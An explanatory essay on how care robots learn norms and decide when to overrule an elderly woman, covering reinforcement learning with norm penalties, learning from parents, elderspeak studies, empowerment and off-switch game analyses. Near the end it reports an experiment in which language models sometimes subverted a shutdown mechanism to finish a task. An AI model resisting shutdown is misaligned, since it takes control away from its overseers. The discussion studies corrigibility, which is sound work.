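A robot that has learned a norm still has to follow it. Many robots learn their behaviour through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions, receives points for good results and settles on the actions that score highest. If the program receives points only for finishing tasks, it will break a norm whenever doing so scores more points.

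One remedy is a *restraining bolt*, which gives the program extra points for satisfying a written rule. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains why this can fail for rules that contain an "if". Take the rule "if she refuses the bath, don't bathe her". In logic, the robot satisfies this rule whenever she hasn't refused, so it could keep earning points by never offering a bath. The researchers call this "procrastination". Their *normative* restraining bolt deducts points for violations instead, so the robot gains nothing by stalling.

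Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, let designers rank the norms and then calculate the deductions needed to enforce the ranking. In their test, a simulated merchant must reach a market before sunset and, as a lower priority, stay out of areas with bandits. The merchant crosses one such area because it can't reach the market otherwise, then avoids a second, although going through it would bring in more goods.

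The method can also handle norms about what to do after a violation. A care robot might have the norm "don't move her against her wishes" and a second one, "if you have done so, tell a nurse". Designers can suspend a norm without repeating the slowest part of the calculation, which took about two and a half hours and needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for the merchant's two norms.

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) avoid this calculation by searching for suitable deductions, and use neural networks to handle more complex settings. They tested the approach on the arcade game Pac-Man. With a rule against eating ghosts, the average number eaten fell from more than 3.6 per game to less than 0.01. The score fell by more than 40% because ghosts are worth a lot of points.

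They also argue against strict rankings. A self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. A robot whose highest norm is never to cause a fall would never help anyone out of bed. Their alternative lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. This is more practical, but someone still has to weigh *D* against *O* by deciding how much added safety justifies one more wrongful override.

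In both studies, the designers write the norms. The methods can make a robot follow a rule about refused baths, but they can't show whether the rule is good. Still, people can inspect written norms, like the Andersons' principles. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify its actions, even when two norms conflict. An agent that has learned only which action to choose can't represent the conflict, so it couldn't tell a nurse why it left a resident unwashed.

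### When the norm itself is the problem

Like rules from surveys, rules taken from observed norms can impose an idea of what is good for people, either that of whoever selects them or that of the majority. The philosophers who raised these two objections describe five other problems with robots that follow norms.

One problem is *norm bias*. People know their own group's norms well and often don't notice those of others. Suppose most residents accept help in the bath from any carer. A robot that learned from them may never have encountered a woman whose religion forbids a man to bathe her. If she refused help, it might misread her reason and offer warmer water.

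In *pluralistic ignorance*, people keep up a norm that many of them privately dislike, because each thinks the others support it. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many students disliked heavy drinking and wrongly thought they were unusual. Similarly, every carer on a night shift might think it cruel to wake residents at five for a wash, but do it anyway because the others seem to approve. A robot that watched them would learn to do the same. It would then seem to support the practice too, which would make it harder for any carer to object.

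People sometimes continue a practice they all know is bad because it is the easiest option. The staff may all agree that residents should choose their own bedtime, and still have everyone in bed by eight because that is how the evening runs. A carer who lets one man stay up makes work for a colleague. A robot that copied the staff's behavior would send him to bed at eight, while one that followed their stated values would call them at eleven to help him into bed, and they might well complain.

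Norms also become outdated, sometimes within weeks. A robot that learned how to treat visitors during the COVID-19 pandemic might still tell a resident to keep away from her grandson years later. Continuous learning helps, but breaking a norm can look the same as beginning to change it. When one nurse starts letting residents skip the weekly bath, nobody can tell which she is doing until her colleagues react. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) note in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* that earlier work on planning with norms did not account for changes in those norms.

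Finally, the robot may *change the norms* around it. Carers who used to ask a resident why she had refused a bath may stop asking once a robot records refusals for them. If the robot is still learning, it would then treat not asking as the local norm, even though it had helped to cause the change. To detect such changes, someone would need to record how staff handle refusals before the robot arrives.

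### Keeping the rule and missing its purpose

A robot can also learn a good norm correctly and apply it badly. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), give the example of a moderator who asks a man to stop interrupting so that someone else can finish. When she later invites him to comment, he shakes his head with his lips pressed together. Everyone finds him childish, although he is doing exactly what she asked.

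A care robot could follow a norm and unintentionally defeat its purpose. Suppose a woman refuses her bath because the water is cold. The robot follows the norm of accepting refusals, so it drains the tub and schedules her next bath for the following week. It has deferred to her, but the norm exists to give her control over what happens to her body, and she wanted a warm bath. With a norm of offering again later, the robot could instead defer too little, by repeating the offer every two minutes.

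Such mistakes are hard to learn from because nobody has broken a rule and people respond with little more than rolled eyes. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that more training examples would solve the problem, and ask how many it would take to teach a machine what "show her some respect" means. They recommend combining learning from data with explicit reasoning about what a norm is for. Language models have improved since 2023 and can usually explain the purpose of a norm like this one. But the robot would still need to find out that the water was cold, most simply by asking her.

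People also judge whether a norm makes sense in a given case. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes simulated agents that learn norms by watching and then simply comply. The paper suggests that better agents would follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new rules with others when that is worth the effort. If a resident refuses a bath, the robot could follow the home's custom on an ordinary day and talk to the resident when something is different, such as a fresh wound.

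### What norms are good for, and what asking adds

A robot should still take norms into account. If carers always knock, wait and ask before touching, a resident knows what will happen next, and a robot that does the same will be easier to live with and probably easier to trust. Local practice can also be better than a designer's guess. The caregivers Stegner and Mutlu observed asked residents' permission even for routine tasks, and a robot that picked up this habit would treat people better than one that did the tasks without asking.

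Arnold and Scheutz reply to the critics that norms apply to any robot in a shared space, whether or not its designers thought about them, and that people often rely on norms to change bad practices. A robot without explicit norms can do just as much harm, and is harder to criticize. This is a good argument for giving robots norms, but a much weaker one for taking those norms from what staff happen to do.

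The best improvement is to ask people what they endorse as well as observe what they do. Malle, Bello and Scheutz recommend this and compare it to travellers asking locals about their customs. How much it helps depends on the problem being addressed.

| Trouble | Effect of asking |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden pressures, such as staffing | Removes most of it, because carers can say what they would do with more time |
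| Pluralistic ignorance | Removes most of it if answers are private, but not if people answer in front of colleagues |
| Path of least resistance | Reveals the gap between practice and belief, but doesn't make the better practice any easier |
| Norm bias | Helps only if someone also asks people outside the main group and acts on their answers |
| Outdated norms | Helps if someone keeps asking |
| Norms changed by the robot | Helps little, because people may have come to endorse the new habit |
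| Rules followed against their purpose | Helps if the question is why the rule exists |

The choice of people to ask matters as much as the choice of questions, because carers can explain why they override a resident's refusal to bathe, but only residents can say what it is like to be overridden.

Observed norms are least useful to a robot in a private home. The 82-year-old woman lives alone, and the robot can watch only a nurse who comes twice a week and a daughter who visits. Norms from a care home would not fit this setting. The closest match is probably the custom between guest and host. A guest who offered her a tablet and heard "no" would drop the subject. That custom is a good guide to how the robot should speak to her and how it should handle the vitamin D. It doesn't cover a third missed dose of an anti-seizure drug, because guests don't usually know whether their host has missed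 a dose.

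## Learning the rule from how parents treat children

Parents know what is at stake when a child refuses medicine or reaches for a knife, whereas a guest who drops the subject of a tablet usually doesn't know what the tablet is for. Many times a day, parents decide whether to allow something, help with it, refuse it or step in. They also hand over control as the child grows. A toddler has to hold a parent's hand near a road, while a ten-year-old may walk to school alone. A robot that learned from parents would therefore see people weigh harm against freedom and adjust that balance as the child's abilities change.

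Parents' motives may also make them better models than the staff of a care home. Staff may override a resident's refusal to bathe because two colleagues are off sick, whereas most parents act largely for the child's sake. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks this kind of care could help with the *alignment problem*, which is how to make an AI system's goals agree with human ones. Most theories of cooperation describe people trading their interests against each other's. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik writes that carers instead extend their own interests to include someone else's.

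However, Gopnik mainly imagines humans raising machines, as in a Ted Chiang novella in which people look after AIs and have to work out when to dictate and when to let go. A caregiving robot would be in the parent's place instead. Gopnik describes a parent as turning a creature who can't make its own decisions into one who can, but the 82-year-old woman has been making hers for over sixty years. Bargaining, which Gopnik finds a poor model for the care of infants, suits this woman fairly well because she can agree in advance on what the robot may do.

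### Four grounds for refusing what someone wants

A robot that simply adopted a person's apparent goals would help a compulsive gambler to gamble. In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) suggests four grounds that could justify a carer in refusing to help. All four apply well to a child who wants to push a metal object into an electrical socket, but less well to an 82-year-old.

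One ground for overriding someone is the carer's own values. A parent can stop a child from touching a live wire simply because the parent doesn't want the child electrocuted. Christian sees a communal version of this in chatbots that refuse to help someone build a bomb. With an adult, this ground justifies refusing to help her harm other people, so the robot could refuse to fetch the woman's car keys after her fourth sherry. It does little to justify overriding her about her own tablet. The robot has no stake in the matter, so "the carer's values" would be those of its manufacturer or buyer, and neither has a parent's responsibility for her.

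A carer can also justify interfering on the grounds that the person will be grateful later. Children may grow up to be grateful for limits on sweets, and by then they will have better judgment, but the woman's judgment will probably be no better later than it is now. The argument still has some merit if she is likely to regret her choice soon, as she might if she stopped her anti-seizure drug and had a seizure next week. But the robot can ask her on a calm day what she would want it to do, which a parent can't usefully ask a toddler. Gratitude is also weak evidence that interfering was right, because the interference may have produced it. After years of a robot managing her evenings, the woman might say she was glad of it, much as some Finnish care-home residents supposed they would get used to anything.

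A carer may also serve a person's higher goals when they conflict with lower ones. Gopnik gives an example: she wanted to write her column but kept getting distracted, so she turned off the internet. This justification carries over best to adults, provided the person ranks the goals herself, as Gopnik did. If the woman has said she wants above all to stay in her own home, the robot may point out that seizures could make this harder. It shouldn't decide for itself that staying at home matters more to her than an evening without drowsiness.

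The remaining ground is objective well-being. Christian cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who has shown that wanting and liking depend on distinct systems in the brain, so a person can crave something without enjoying it. A robot could reasonably ask the woman whether she still enjoys the third sherry. But a general policy of refusing her for the sake of her well-being would be hard paternalism, and the robot would often lack the evidence to judge what is good for her. Christian points out that developers at Netflix know what people watch, but much less about whether a late night of television was good for them. Similarly, the robot has a record of the woman's missed doses but not of how the drug makes her feel.

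Christian accepts that care late in life can't fully follow the pattern of parenting, in which dependence leads to independence. On this view, the carer still prepares the person for an experience of her own, even if that experience is death.

### Inferring a threshold from what parents do

A designer might try to avoid these arguments by learning the rule from parents' behaviour. Observers would record thousands of episodes, noting what the child wanted to do, how risky it was and how the parent responded. A program would then estimate the expected harm (the chance of harm multiplied by its severity) at which parents step in. This method would be a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour.

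Here are five invented episodes with a child of five. The severity points are invented too.

| What the child wants | Chance of harm | Severity | Expected harm | Parent's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jump in a cold puddle | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | Allows it |
| Walk along a low wall | 10% | 10 | 1 | Allows it |
| Climb to the top of a climbing frame | 5% | 40 | 2 | Allows it, but stands underneath |
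| Cut a carrot with a sharp knife | 20% | 20 | 4 | Refuses |
| Chase a ball into the road | 10% | 100 | 10 | Grabs the child |

The parent allows everything up to 2 and stops everything from 4 up, so the program might set the threshold at 3. With many families, the responses would overlap, and the program would instead estimate how the likelihood that a parent steps in rises with expected harm.

Suppose the 82-year-old woman wants to walk to the kitchen without her frame. She has a 5% chance of falling, and because a fall could break her hip, its severity is 80. The expected harm is 4, so a robot with the parent's threshold would stop her.

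When *p* is small, the earlier condition for overriding, *p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, roughly means that the expected harm, *p* × *D*, is greater than *O*, the harm of a wrongful override. The learned threshold of 3 is therefore an estimate of *O* for a child. It is low because a child who can't cut a carrot today will be able to in a few years, doesn't fully understand what a knife can do, and is used to being told no. None of this applies to the woman, so the threshold is too low for her. If wrongly stopping her does ten times as much harm, her threshold is about 30 and the robot should let her walk to the kitchen. But we can't tell from the recorded episodes whether the right multiplier is two, ten or a hundred, because none of them involves caring for an adult.

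Adding older children to the data would not solve this. Suppose the same parent lets a ten-year-old use the knife. The chance of a cut may have fallen to 5%, reducing the expected harm to 1, or the parent may think that a ten-year-old has more right to decide. Skill and authority grow together throughout childhood, so it would be hard to determine from the data which one explains the change. Old age can reduce skill without reducing authority. The woman's hands may shake, but she has as much authority over her own kitchen as she had at 50. A program that had learned from children that less skilled people get less say would treat her like a younger and younger child as her grip weakened. This is probably the most serious problem with the approach, because no amount of data about children can fix it.

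The parent let the child use the climbing frame partly because standing underneath made the climb safer. A program that recorded only "allows it" would miss this precaution. The best thing the robot could do is probably similar: walk beside the woman with an arm out.

### When parents take over a task

Researchers have studied in more detail how parents make the milder decision of when to take over a task their child is struggling with. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model a parent who doesn't know how skilled the child is and learns by watching. At each moment the parent either waits or takes over. The best result is for the child to succeed alone, because the child then learns something. Taking over gets the task done but is worth less, and every moment of waiting has a downside, such as lost time or frustration.

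Two numbers, α and β, represent what the parent believes about the child's skill. The estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is *m* = α / (α + β), and each failure adds 1 to β. The value of waiting is

−*c* + *m* × *R* + (1 − *m*) × *V*

where *c* is the cost of waiting, *R* is the value of the child's success and *V* is the value of the parent's position after another failure. The parent takes over once waiting is worth less than taking over.

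Suppose that taking over is worth 0, the child's success is worth 1 and each wait carries a penalty of 0.1. A parent who starts with α and β both at 1, which gives the child an even chance of success, takes over after nine failures. If the penalty is 0.2, the parent takes over after four. A parent who expects less of the child also takes over sooner. With the penalty at 0.1, a parent who starts with α at 1 and β at 4, which gives the child a 20% chance, takes over after six failures.

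Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with 60 parents whose four- or five-year-olds were putting on hockey gear, a job with 11 steps. Half the parents had read a note saying that dressing builds life skills. Parents took over more on harder steps and when they rated their child as less capable, and took over less if they had read the note. When they considered the child highly skilled, the difficulty of the step made no clear difference. The model reproduced these patterns, although the researchers had fitted two of its parameters to the same data. Parents rated their child's skill only afterwards, so some may have given lower ratings because they had just fastened most of the straps themselves.

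The model has no term for danger, so it can't be used to decide when the robot should stop someone from walking to the kitchen. It is better suited to smaller decisions, such as whether the robot should fasten the woman's cardigan. Even then, the robot shouldn't weigh time and learning as parents do. Parents take over sooner when they are in a hurry, but a robot in a private home rarely needs to hurry. Parents also wait longer when the child will learn something. The woman may have nothing to learn about buttons and still want to do them herself, so the robot has to learn from her how much that matters.

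### Parents underestimate children

Even if parents' values were right for an adult, their estimates of ability might be wrong. Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard, in *Parents underestimate young children's abilities which may undermine their parenting practices*, asked 100 American parents how much of various tasks their four- or five-year-old could do alone. On average, the parents' answers were about 20 percentage points lower than what children of that age can do. Parents also thought putting on hockey gear would take 5.5 minutes, but children took 2.8.

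The researchers then compared 30 parents' estimates with their own children's performance and found that parents also underestimated the children. The parents had some idea of how their child compared with others, since those who gave lower estimates tended to have slower children. But they underestimated how often a struggling child would eventually succeed. After watching, 40% remarked without prompting that their child was more competent than they had realized.

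Nearly every child could finish these tasks, so parents had almost no room to overestimate the children. The study therefore can't show that parents underestimate children in general. Earlier research found that parents of children this age often overestimate them on simple tasks such as counting.

The errors matter for a robot that learns from parents because it would have to infer what they believed. Suppose the real chance of a cut in the carrot episode is 8%, not the 20% the parent imagines. The expected harm is then 1.6, which is lower than for the climb the parent allowed. A program using the real figure would probably respond to the parent's refusal by lowering the threshold, turning the parent's mistaken estimate into a rule of extra caution.

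### What unwanted help does

Taking over can also change the person being helped. *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) describes an American experiment by Leonard and colleagues in which an adult told four- and five-year-olds that a task was hard and offered to do it for them. These children then persisted less on the next task. Because the experimenters controlled who received the help, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between families.

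Sierksma and Brummelman tested whether giving children hints instead of answers avoids the problem. In three experiments, 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine worked on puzzles. In the first, the computer showed every child a score of three out of six, whatever the real score, and then a message that a researcher had decided the child needed the correct answer, a hint or no help. Across the three experiments, children who got help rated their own ability lower than children who got none, enjoyed the puzzles less and thought they needed more help. Hints had largely the same effects as answers. The effects were modest, and they found no clear drop in persistence, but children who got help in the last experiment chose fewer challenges afterwards.

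Studies of older offspring have looked at overparenting, which means controlling or protecting children more than is normal for their age. *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 44 studies with 21,607 participants. Overparenting had a correlation of 0.20 with depression and 0.16 with anxiety. These correlations are small, since 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in depression. About 83% of the studies measured overparenting and mental health at the same time, so some parents may have been overprotective because their child was already anxious. The link with anxiety was stronger for young adults (0.175) than for adolescents (0.113), as one would expect if control does more harm to people who are ready to do without it.

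The participants in these overparenting studies were mostly in their teens and early twenties, so the studies don't directly show how unwanted help affects an 82-year-old woman. Unlike a child, she has had decades to form a view of what she can do. But she may already suspect that she is losing abilities, and a robot that fastens her cardigan unasked would seem to confirm it. She may also be less likely to recover a skill she stops practising.

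### Adults whom carers address like children

Some carers already treat adults the way parents treat children. Researchers use the term *elderspeak* for a way of talking to older people that resembles baby talk, with a high, exaggerated pitch, short sentences, pet names and "we" in place of "you". *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) gives the example of a nurse with a pill who says, "Alright dear, here comes our pill. We take it nice and easy, okay?"

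Williams, Herman and Gajewski studied how people with dementia respond when staff use this kind of baby talk, known as elderspeak. The estimated probability that a resident would resist care was 55% after elderspeak and 26% after normal talk. Both estimates are considerably uncertain, with 95% intervals of 44% to 66% and 12% to 44%. Staff may also use more elderspeak with people they expect to resist, which would produce some of the difference even if elderspeak did no harm.

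A later trial makes it more likely that carers' speech itself affects resistance. For *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017), Williams, Perkhounkova and Herman randomly assigned 13 nursing homes to receive communication training or not, and filmed 29 staff caring for 27 people with dementia. The training reduced elderspeak, and resistance fell more where elderspeak fell more. Random assignment directly supports only the first finding, because the researchers didn't assign how much each carer improved. Still, the two studies' results are consistent, and speaking normally to people takes very little effort.

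Elderspeak is common enough that a robot could learn it by listening to hospital staff and treat it as the normal way to talk to patients. Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, recorded 88 care encounters between 16 patients and 53 nursing staff in one American hospital. Elderspeak occurred in 96.6% of the encounters, and patients rejected care in 48.9%.

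A robot that learned from parents when to overrule someone could misread resistance. Suppose it tells a man with dementia that "we" need "our" bath, and he pushes its arm away. If it takes this as a sign that he can't manage his own care, it may become more controlling, and he may push harder. To break this loop, the robot has to consider whether its own behaviour caused the refusal.

García argues against rejecting elderspeak entirely. Shorter, simpler sentences can help older people understand, and some have found even the exaggerated tone supportive. Elderspeak seems to become condescending when its features are combined, especially simple sentences and a sing-song voice. García also suggests that people with advanced dementia may need more directive speech than those at an early stage. A robot could therefore simplify its sentences for someone who has trouble following them, while keeping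 its normal tone and addressing her as "you".

### Copying the method without the threshold

A robot can copy how good parents match help to ability without copying the level of harm at which they step in. Good parents consider what this child can do on this task, help no more than necessary, watch what happens and reduce their help as the child improves. This method doesn't require the parent's authority over the child, so most of it can apply to an adult.

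The rule learned from parents needs two changes. First, the robot should estimate ability separately for each task, and distinguish the ability to do something from the ability to decide about it. A woman who can't open a pill bottle may still understand what is in it. She needs help with the lid, but her weak grip is no reason to doubt her decision if she refuses the pills. Second, the robot must expect ability to change in both directions. Someone who has had a stroke may recover the use of a hand within months, while someone with dementia may slowly need more help.

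Handing control back is the parental habit most worth copying, and the easiest to forget. Parents expect a child to take over eventually, and the child usually insists on it, but few people expect this of an 82-year-old. If the robot starts sorting her tablets when she comes home from hospital, it may still be doing so a year later because nobody asked whether she wanted to do it herself. Christian argues that real care includes enabling people to stop needing it, and to care for one another. The robot could offer every few weeks to let her sort the tablets while it checks the result, and accept her answer if she prefers to leave the job to it.

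### Empowerment

Researchers have a formal measure of how much control someone has, which they call *empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

empowerment = the maximum of *I*(*A*; *S*) over all ways of choosing *A*

Here *A* is the person's action and *S* is the state of the world some time later. *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one from knowing the other. If each action reliably leads to a different outcome, her empowerment is 3 bits when there are eight possible outcomes and 1 bit when there are two. If nothing she does makes a difference, her empowerment is zero.

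In the tablet case, the woman can say yes or no, and either the tablet goes into her mouth or it doesn't. If the robot always does as she says, she has 1 bit of control. If it overrides every refusal, she has none. If it accepts every yes but overrides half of her refusals at random, the formula gives log₂(1.25), or about 0.32 bits. Overriding half of her refusals therefore removes about two thirds of her control.

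Empowerment is an attractive goal for an assistant because it only requires keeping the person able to get what she wants, without knowing what that is. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, Du and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can avoid mistakes an assistant makes when it guesses a person's goal wrongly, and they tested the approach with people on a difficult simulated remote-control task. More recently, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to a programming assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make. The 18 people who compared it with a conventional assistant preferred it about three quarters of the time. This resembles a parent who holds the shoe steady and lets the child tie the lace. But a lifting robot's mistakes are harder to undo than a bad code suggestion, which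 the programmer can delete.

A robot in a home or hospital usually affects more than one person, and helping one can harm another. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner simulated assistants in small grid worlds with several people. An assistant that maximized one person's empowerment could greatly reduce another's influence over the shared space. Maximizing their joint empowerment reduced the problem, but the person the assistant was meant to serve then did less well. In a care home, a robot that cleared the corridor to give one resident more routes might leave her neighbour's walking frame out of reach.

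The result also depends heavily on how far ahead the robot looks. Accepting the woman's refusal gives her the most control over the next ten minutes, but over the next year a serious seizure could take away far more control than one forced tablet would. A robot that maximized her empowerment over that year might therefore conclude that it should force her. The argument from future autonomy has the same flaw. A person may also want things that reduce what she can later bring about, such as going to bed, giving away her car, letting the robot choose supper or refusing treatment at the end of her life.

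Empowerment therefore works better as a warning than as a goal. If a planned action would sharply reduce the woman's control over the next hour and she hasn't agreed to it, the robot should stop and look for another way. Blocking a doorway or ignoring the word "stop" would trigger the warning, but a reminder about the tablet would not. The measure counts her options without weighing how much each one matters to her. Replacing the sherry with a second kind of tea would leave the total unchanged, and only she can tell the robot whether she would miss the sherry.

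## Learning from the person's own choices

A robot could find out whether the woman would miss the sherry by offering her sherry and tea for a few weeks and noting which she takes. It would then be learning its rule from the person it serves, not from ethicists, survey respondents, care staff or parents, so it would be less likely to impose other people's idea of what is good for her. But it has to assume that what she does is a fair guide to what she wants.

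### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and looking for the rewards that would explain it. The program describes each option by its features, such as how sweet a drink is, and estimates how much weight the person gives each one.

Most versions allow for slips. In a common model, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to

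exp(value of the option / β)

where β measures how erratic the person is. With β near zero she always picks what she values most, and with a very large β she picks at random.

Suppose the robot considers two possibilities equally likely: the woman prefers sherry to tea by 1 point, or tea to sherry by 1 point. With β at 1, she picks her favourite 73% of the time. If she takes sherry on the first evening, the robot's probability that she prefers it rises from 50% to 73%. A second sherry raises it to 88% and a third to 95%. If she has tea on the fourth evening, the probability falls back to 88%.

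In this method the robot only watches, whereas in an assistance game the person and the robot act together. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines an assistance game as one in which they take turns pursuing the human's objective, which the human knows and the robot at first does not. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles behind the idea: the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

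Because the person and the robot want the same result, the person has a reason to teach the robot. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that teaching can be much more efficient than letting the robot imitate. It can also go badly wrong if the robot misreads the lesson. The woman might push her cup away to mean "later", and the robot might conclude that she dislikes tea.

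### Act, stop or ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to work out when a robot has a reason to defer. The robot can carry out a planned action without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the game fits any situation in which a machine can leave a decision to a human.

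In an invented example, an 82-year-old woman is still in her armchair at ten in the evening with her eyes half shut. The robot can help her to bed at once, leave her alone, or offer help and wait for an answer. Helping her to bed is worth +4 to her if she wants to go, and −6 if she is staying up for her grandson's phone call. Leaving her alone is worth 0. The robot is 90% sure that she wants to go to bed.

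Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.0. If the robot asks first and she always gives the right answer, she gets the help when she wants it and keeps her chair when she doesn't, which is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Asking adds 0.6 because it removes a 10% chance of losing 6 points.

So a robot that is 90% sure still has a reason to ask. A robot that is completely sure does not, because asking and acting are then both worth 4. Nor does a robot that treats her answer as a random event that reveals nothing about what she wants.

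### When she may answer wrongly

She is drowsy, so she might refuse help she would have been glad of, or accept help she doesn't want. Let *e* be the probability that she judges wrongly, as in the model Wängberg and colleagues analyse. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 4 − 0.1 × *e* × 6 = 3.6 − 4.2*e*

This exceeds 3.0 only when *e* is below about 0.14. If she gives the wrong answer one time in five, a robot that follows this calculation will lift her without asking.

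| Robot's probability that she wants help | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defers while *e* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0 | 2.4 − 4.8*e* | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 3.6 − 4.2*e* | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 3.96 − 4.02*e* | 0.015 |

A robot that is 60% sure should ask anyone who judges better than a coin toss, but at 99% it should ask only someone who is almost never wrong. This is awkward for a robot that learns, because each evening of observation tends to make it surer. It might ask the person it cares for in March and no longer ask her by September, even though her judgment is just as good.

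Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

reason to defer = σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*

Here μ is the action's expected value and σ² is the variance, which measures the robot's doubt. *S* is how steeply her chance of agreeing rises as the action gets better for her, and *C* is the chance that her answer contradicts the robot's best guess. Doubt is a reason to ask her only to the extent that her answers reflect what is good for her.

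Their example of someone the machine shouldn't ask is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They think it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, but add that this clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. The robot's calculation will reflect that distinction only if its estimate of *e* does. If the robot counts every refusal of help it considers good as a mistake, it is measuring how often the person disagrees with it, and it will conclude that the people who disagree most are the least worth asking.

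The direction of her errors also matters. Wängberg and colleagues allow one error rate for good actions and another for bad ones. Suppose the woman accepts all help, whether she wants it or not, because she doesn't want to be a nuisance. Deferring is then worth 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0, the same as not asking. The robot would need a better question, such as "bed now, or after the phone call?"

They also argue that the robot and the human can be in conflict even though the robot works for her benefit, because the two may have different ideas of what is good for her. If the robot thinks she is too irrational to decide, it will prefer not to let her, which is paternalism.

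### A price for overruling her

So far, lifting her against her will has counted as bad only because the robot might be mistaken about whether she wants to go to bed. Many people would object to overruling her even when the robot is right, so suppose the designer subtracts 2 points from the robot's score whenever it does something she would have refused.

If the robot acts without asking, the probability that she would have refused is 0.1 × (1 − *e*) + 0.9 × *e*, or 0.1 + 0.8*e*. Acting is now worth

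3.0 − 2 × (0.1 + 0.8*e*) = 2.8 − 1.6*e*

Deferring is still worth 3.6 − 4.2*e*, and it is the better choice when *e* is below about 0.31. The robot therefore now asks the same woman, who gave the wrong answer one time in five (*e* = 0.2).

The choice of 2 needs justification, because the limit depends on the charge. With a charge of 3, the limit is 0.5. With a charge of 4, the most the help could be worth, the robot never gains by overruling a refusal. A charge of 2 also gives little protection against a very confident robot, since at 99% certainty it raises the limit only from 1.5% to about 4%.

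The extra 2 has to come from outside the model. The +4 and −6 are estimates of what being in bed or in the chair is worth to her, and the robot can improve them by watching her. It can even learn how much she hates being moved against her will, which belongs in the −6. The extra 2 covers the case where she says no, is mistaken by her own standards and might be grateful in the morning. Whether the robot still wrongs her by lifting her, and how that wrong compares with a stiff neck, are moral questions that it can't answer from her past choices. The same difficulty arises with *O*, the harm of a wrongful override. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a penalty for disabling the off switch as a possible extension, but don't say how large it should be.

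A designer can also rank an order to shut down above any amount of success at a task. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give shutdown orders this *lexical priority* in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They cite an experiment in which 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, so it would be unwise to assume that a talking robot will stop when told.

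For a care robot, "stop" is the obvious candidate for lexical priority. The robot could still help people out of bed, unlike under the strict rankings that Neufeld and her colleagues criticized, because the rule applies only once somebody says "stop". The designer would still have to define stopping so that it includes lowering the person safely first. Giving a command lexical priority is also a moral judgment, and a stronger one than setting a penalty of 2.

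### When the robot knows something she doesn't

In the original game, the woman knows everything relevant to the decision. In practice, the robot may have read that her new painkiller causes dizziness, and she may not know this. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that a robot with information the human lacks can have a reason to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

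One example is an assistant that deletes files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one its code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code is waiting. The best she can do is refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new-system code and runs old-system code without asking, since the worst result of running old-system code is −1.

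Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave the decision entirely to the human. So the robot should tell the woman about the dizziness and then let her decide. But letting the two exchange only a limited amount of information can make the best strategy less deferential, because a few words may be enough to coordinate on a plan in which the robot sometimes acts alone.

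*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why a robot might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might be unsure that it will learn what the person actually prefers. The second seems common in care, where a tired person may say "yes, yes" just to make the robot go away.

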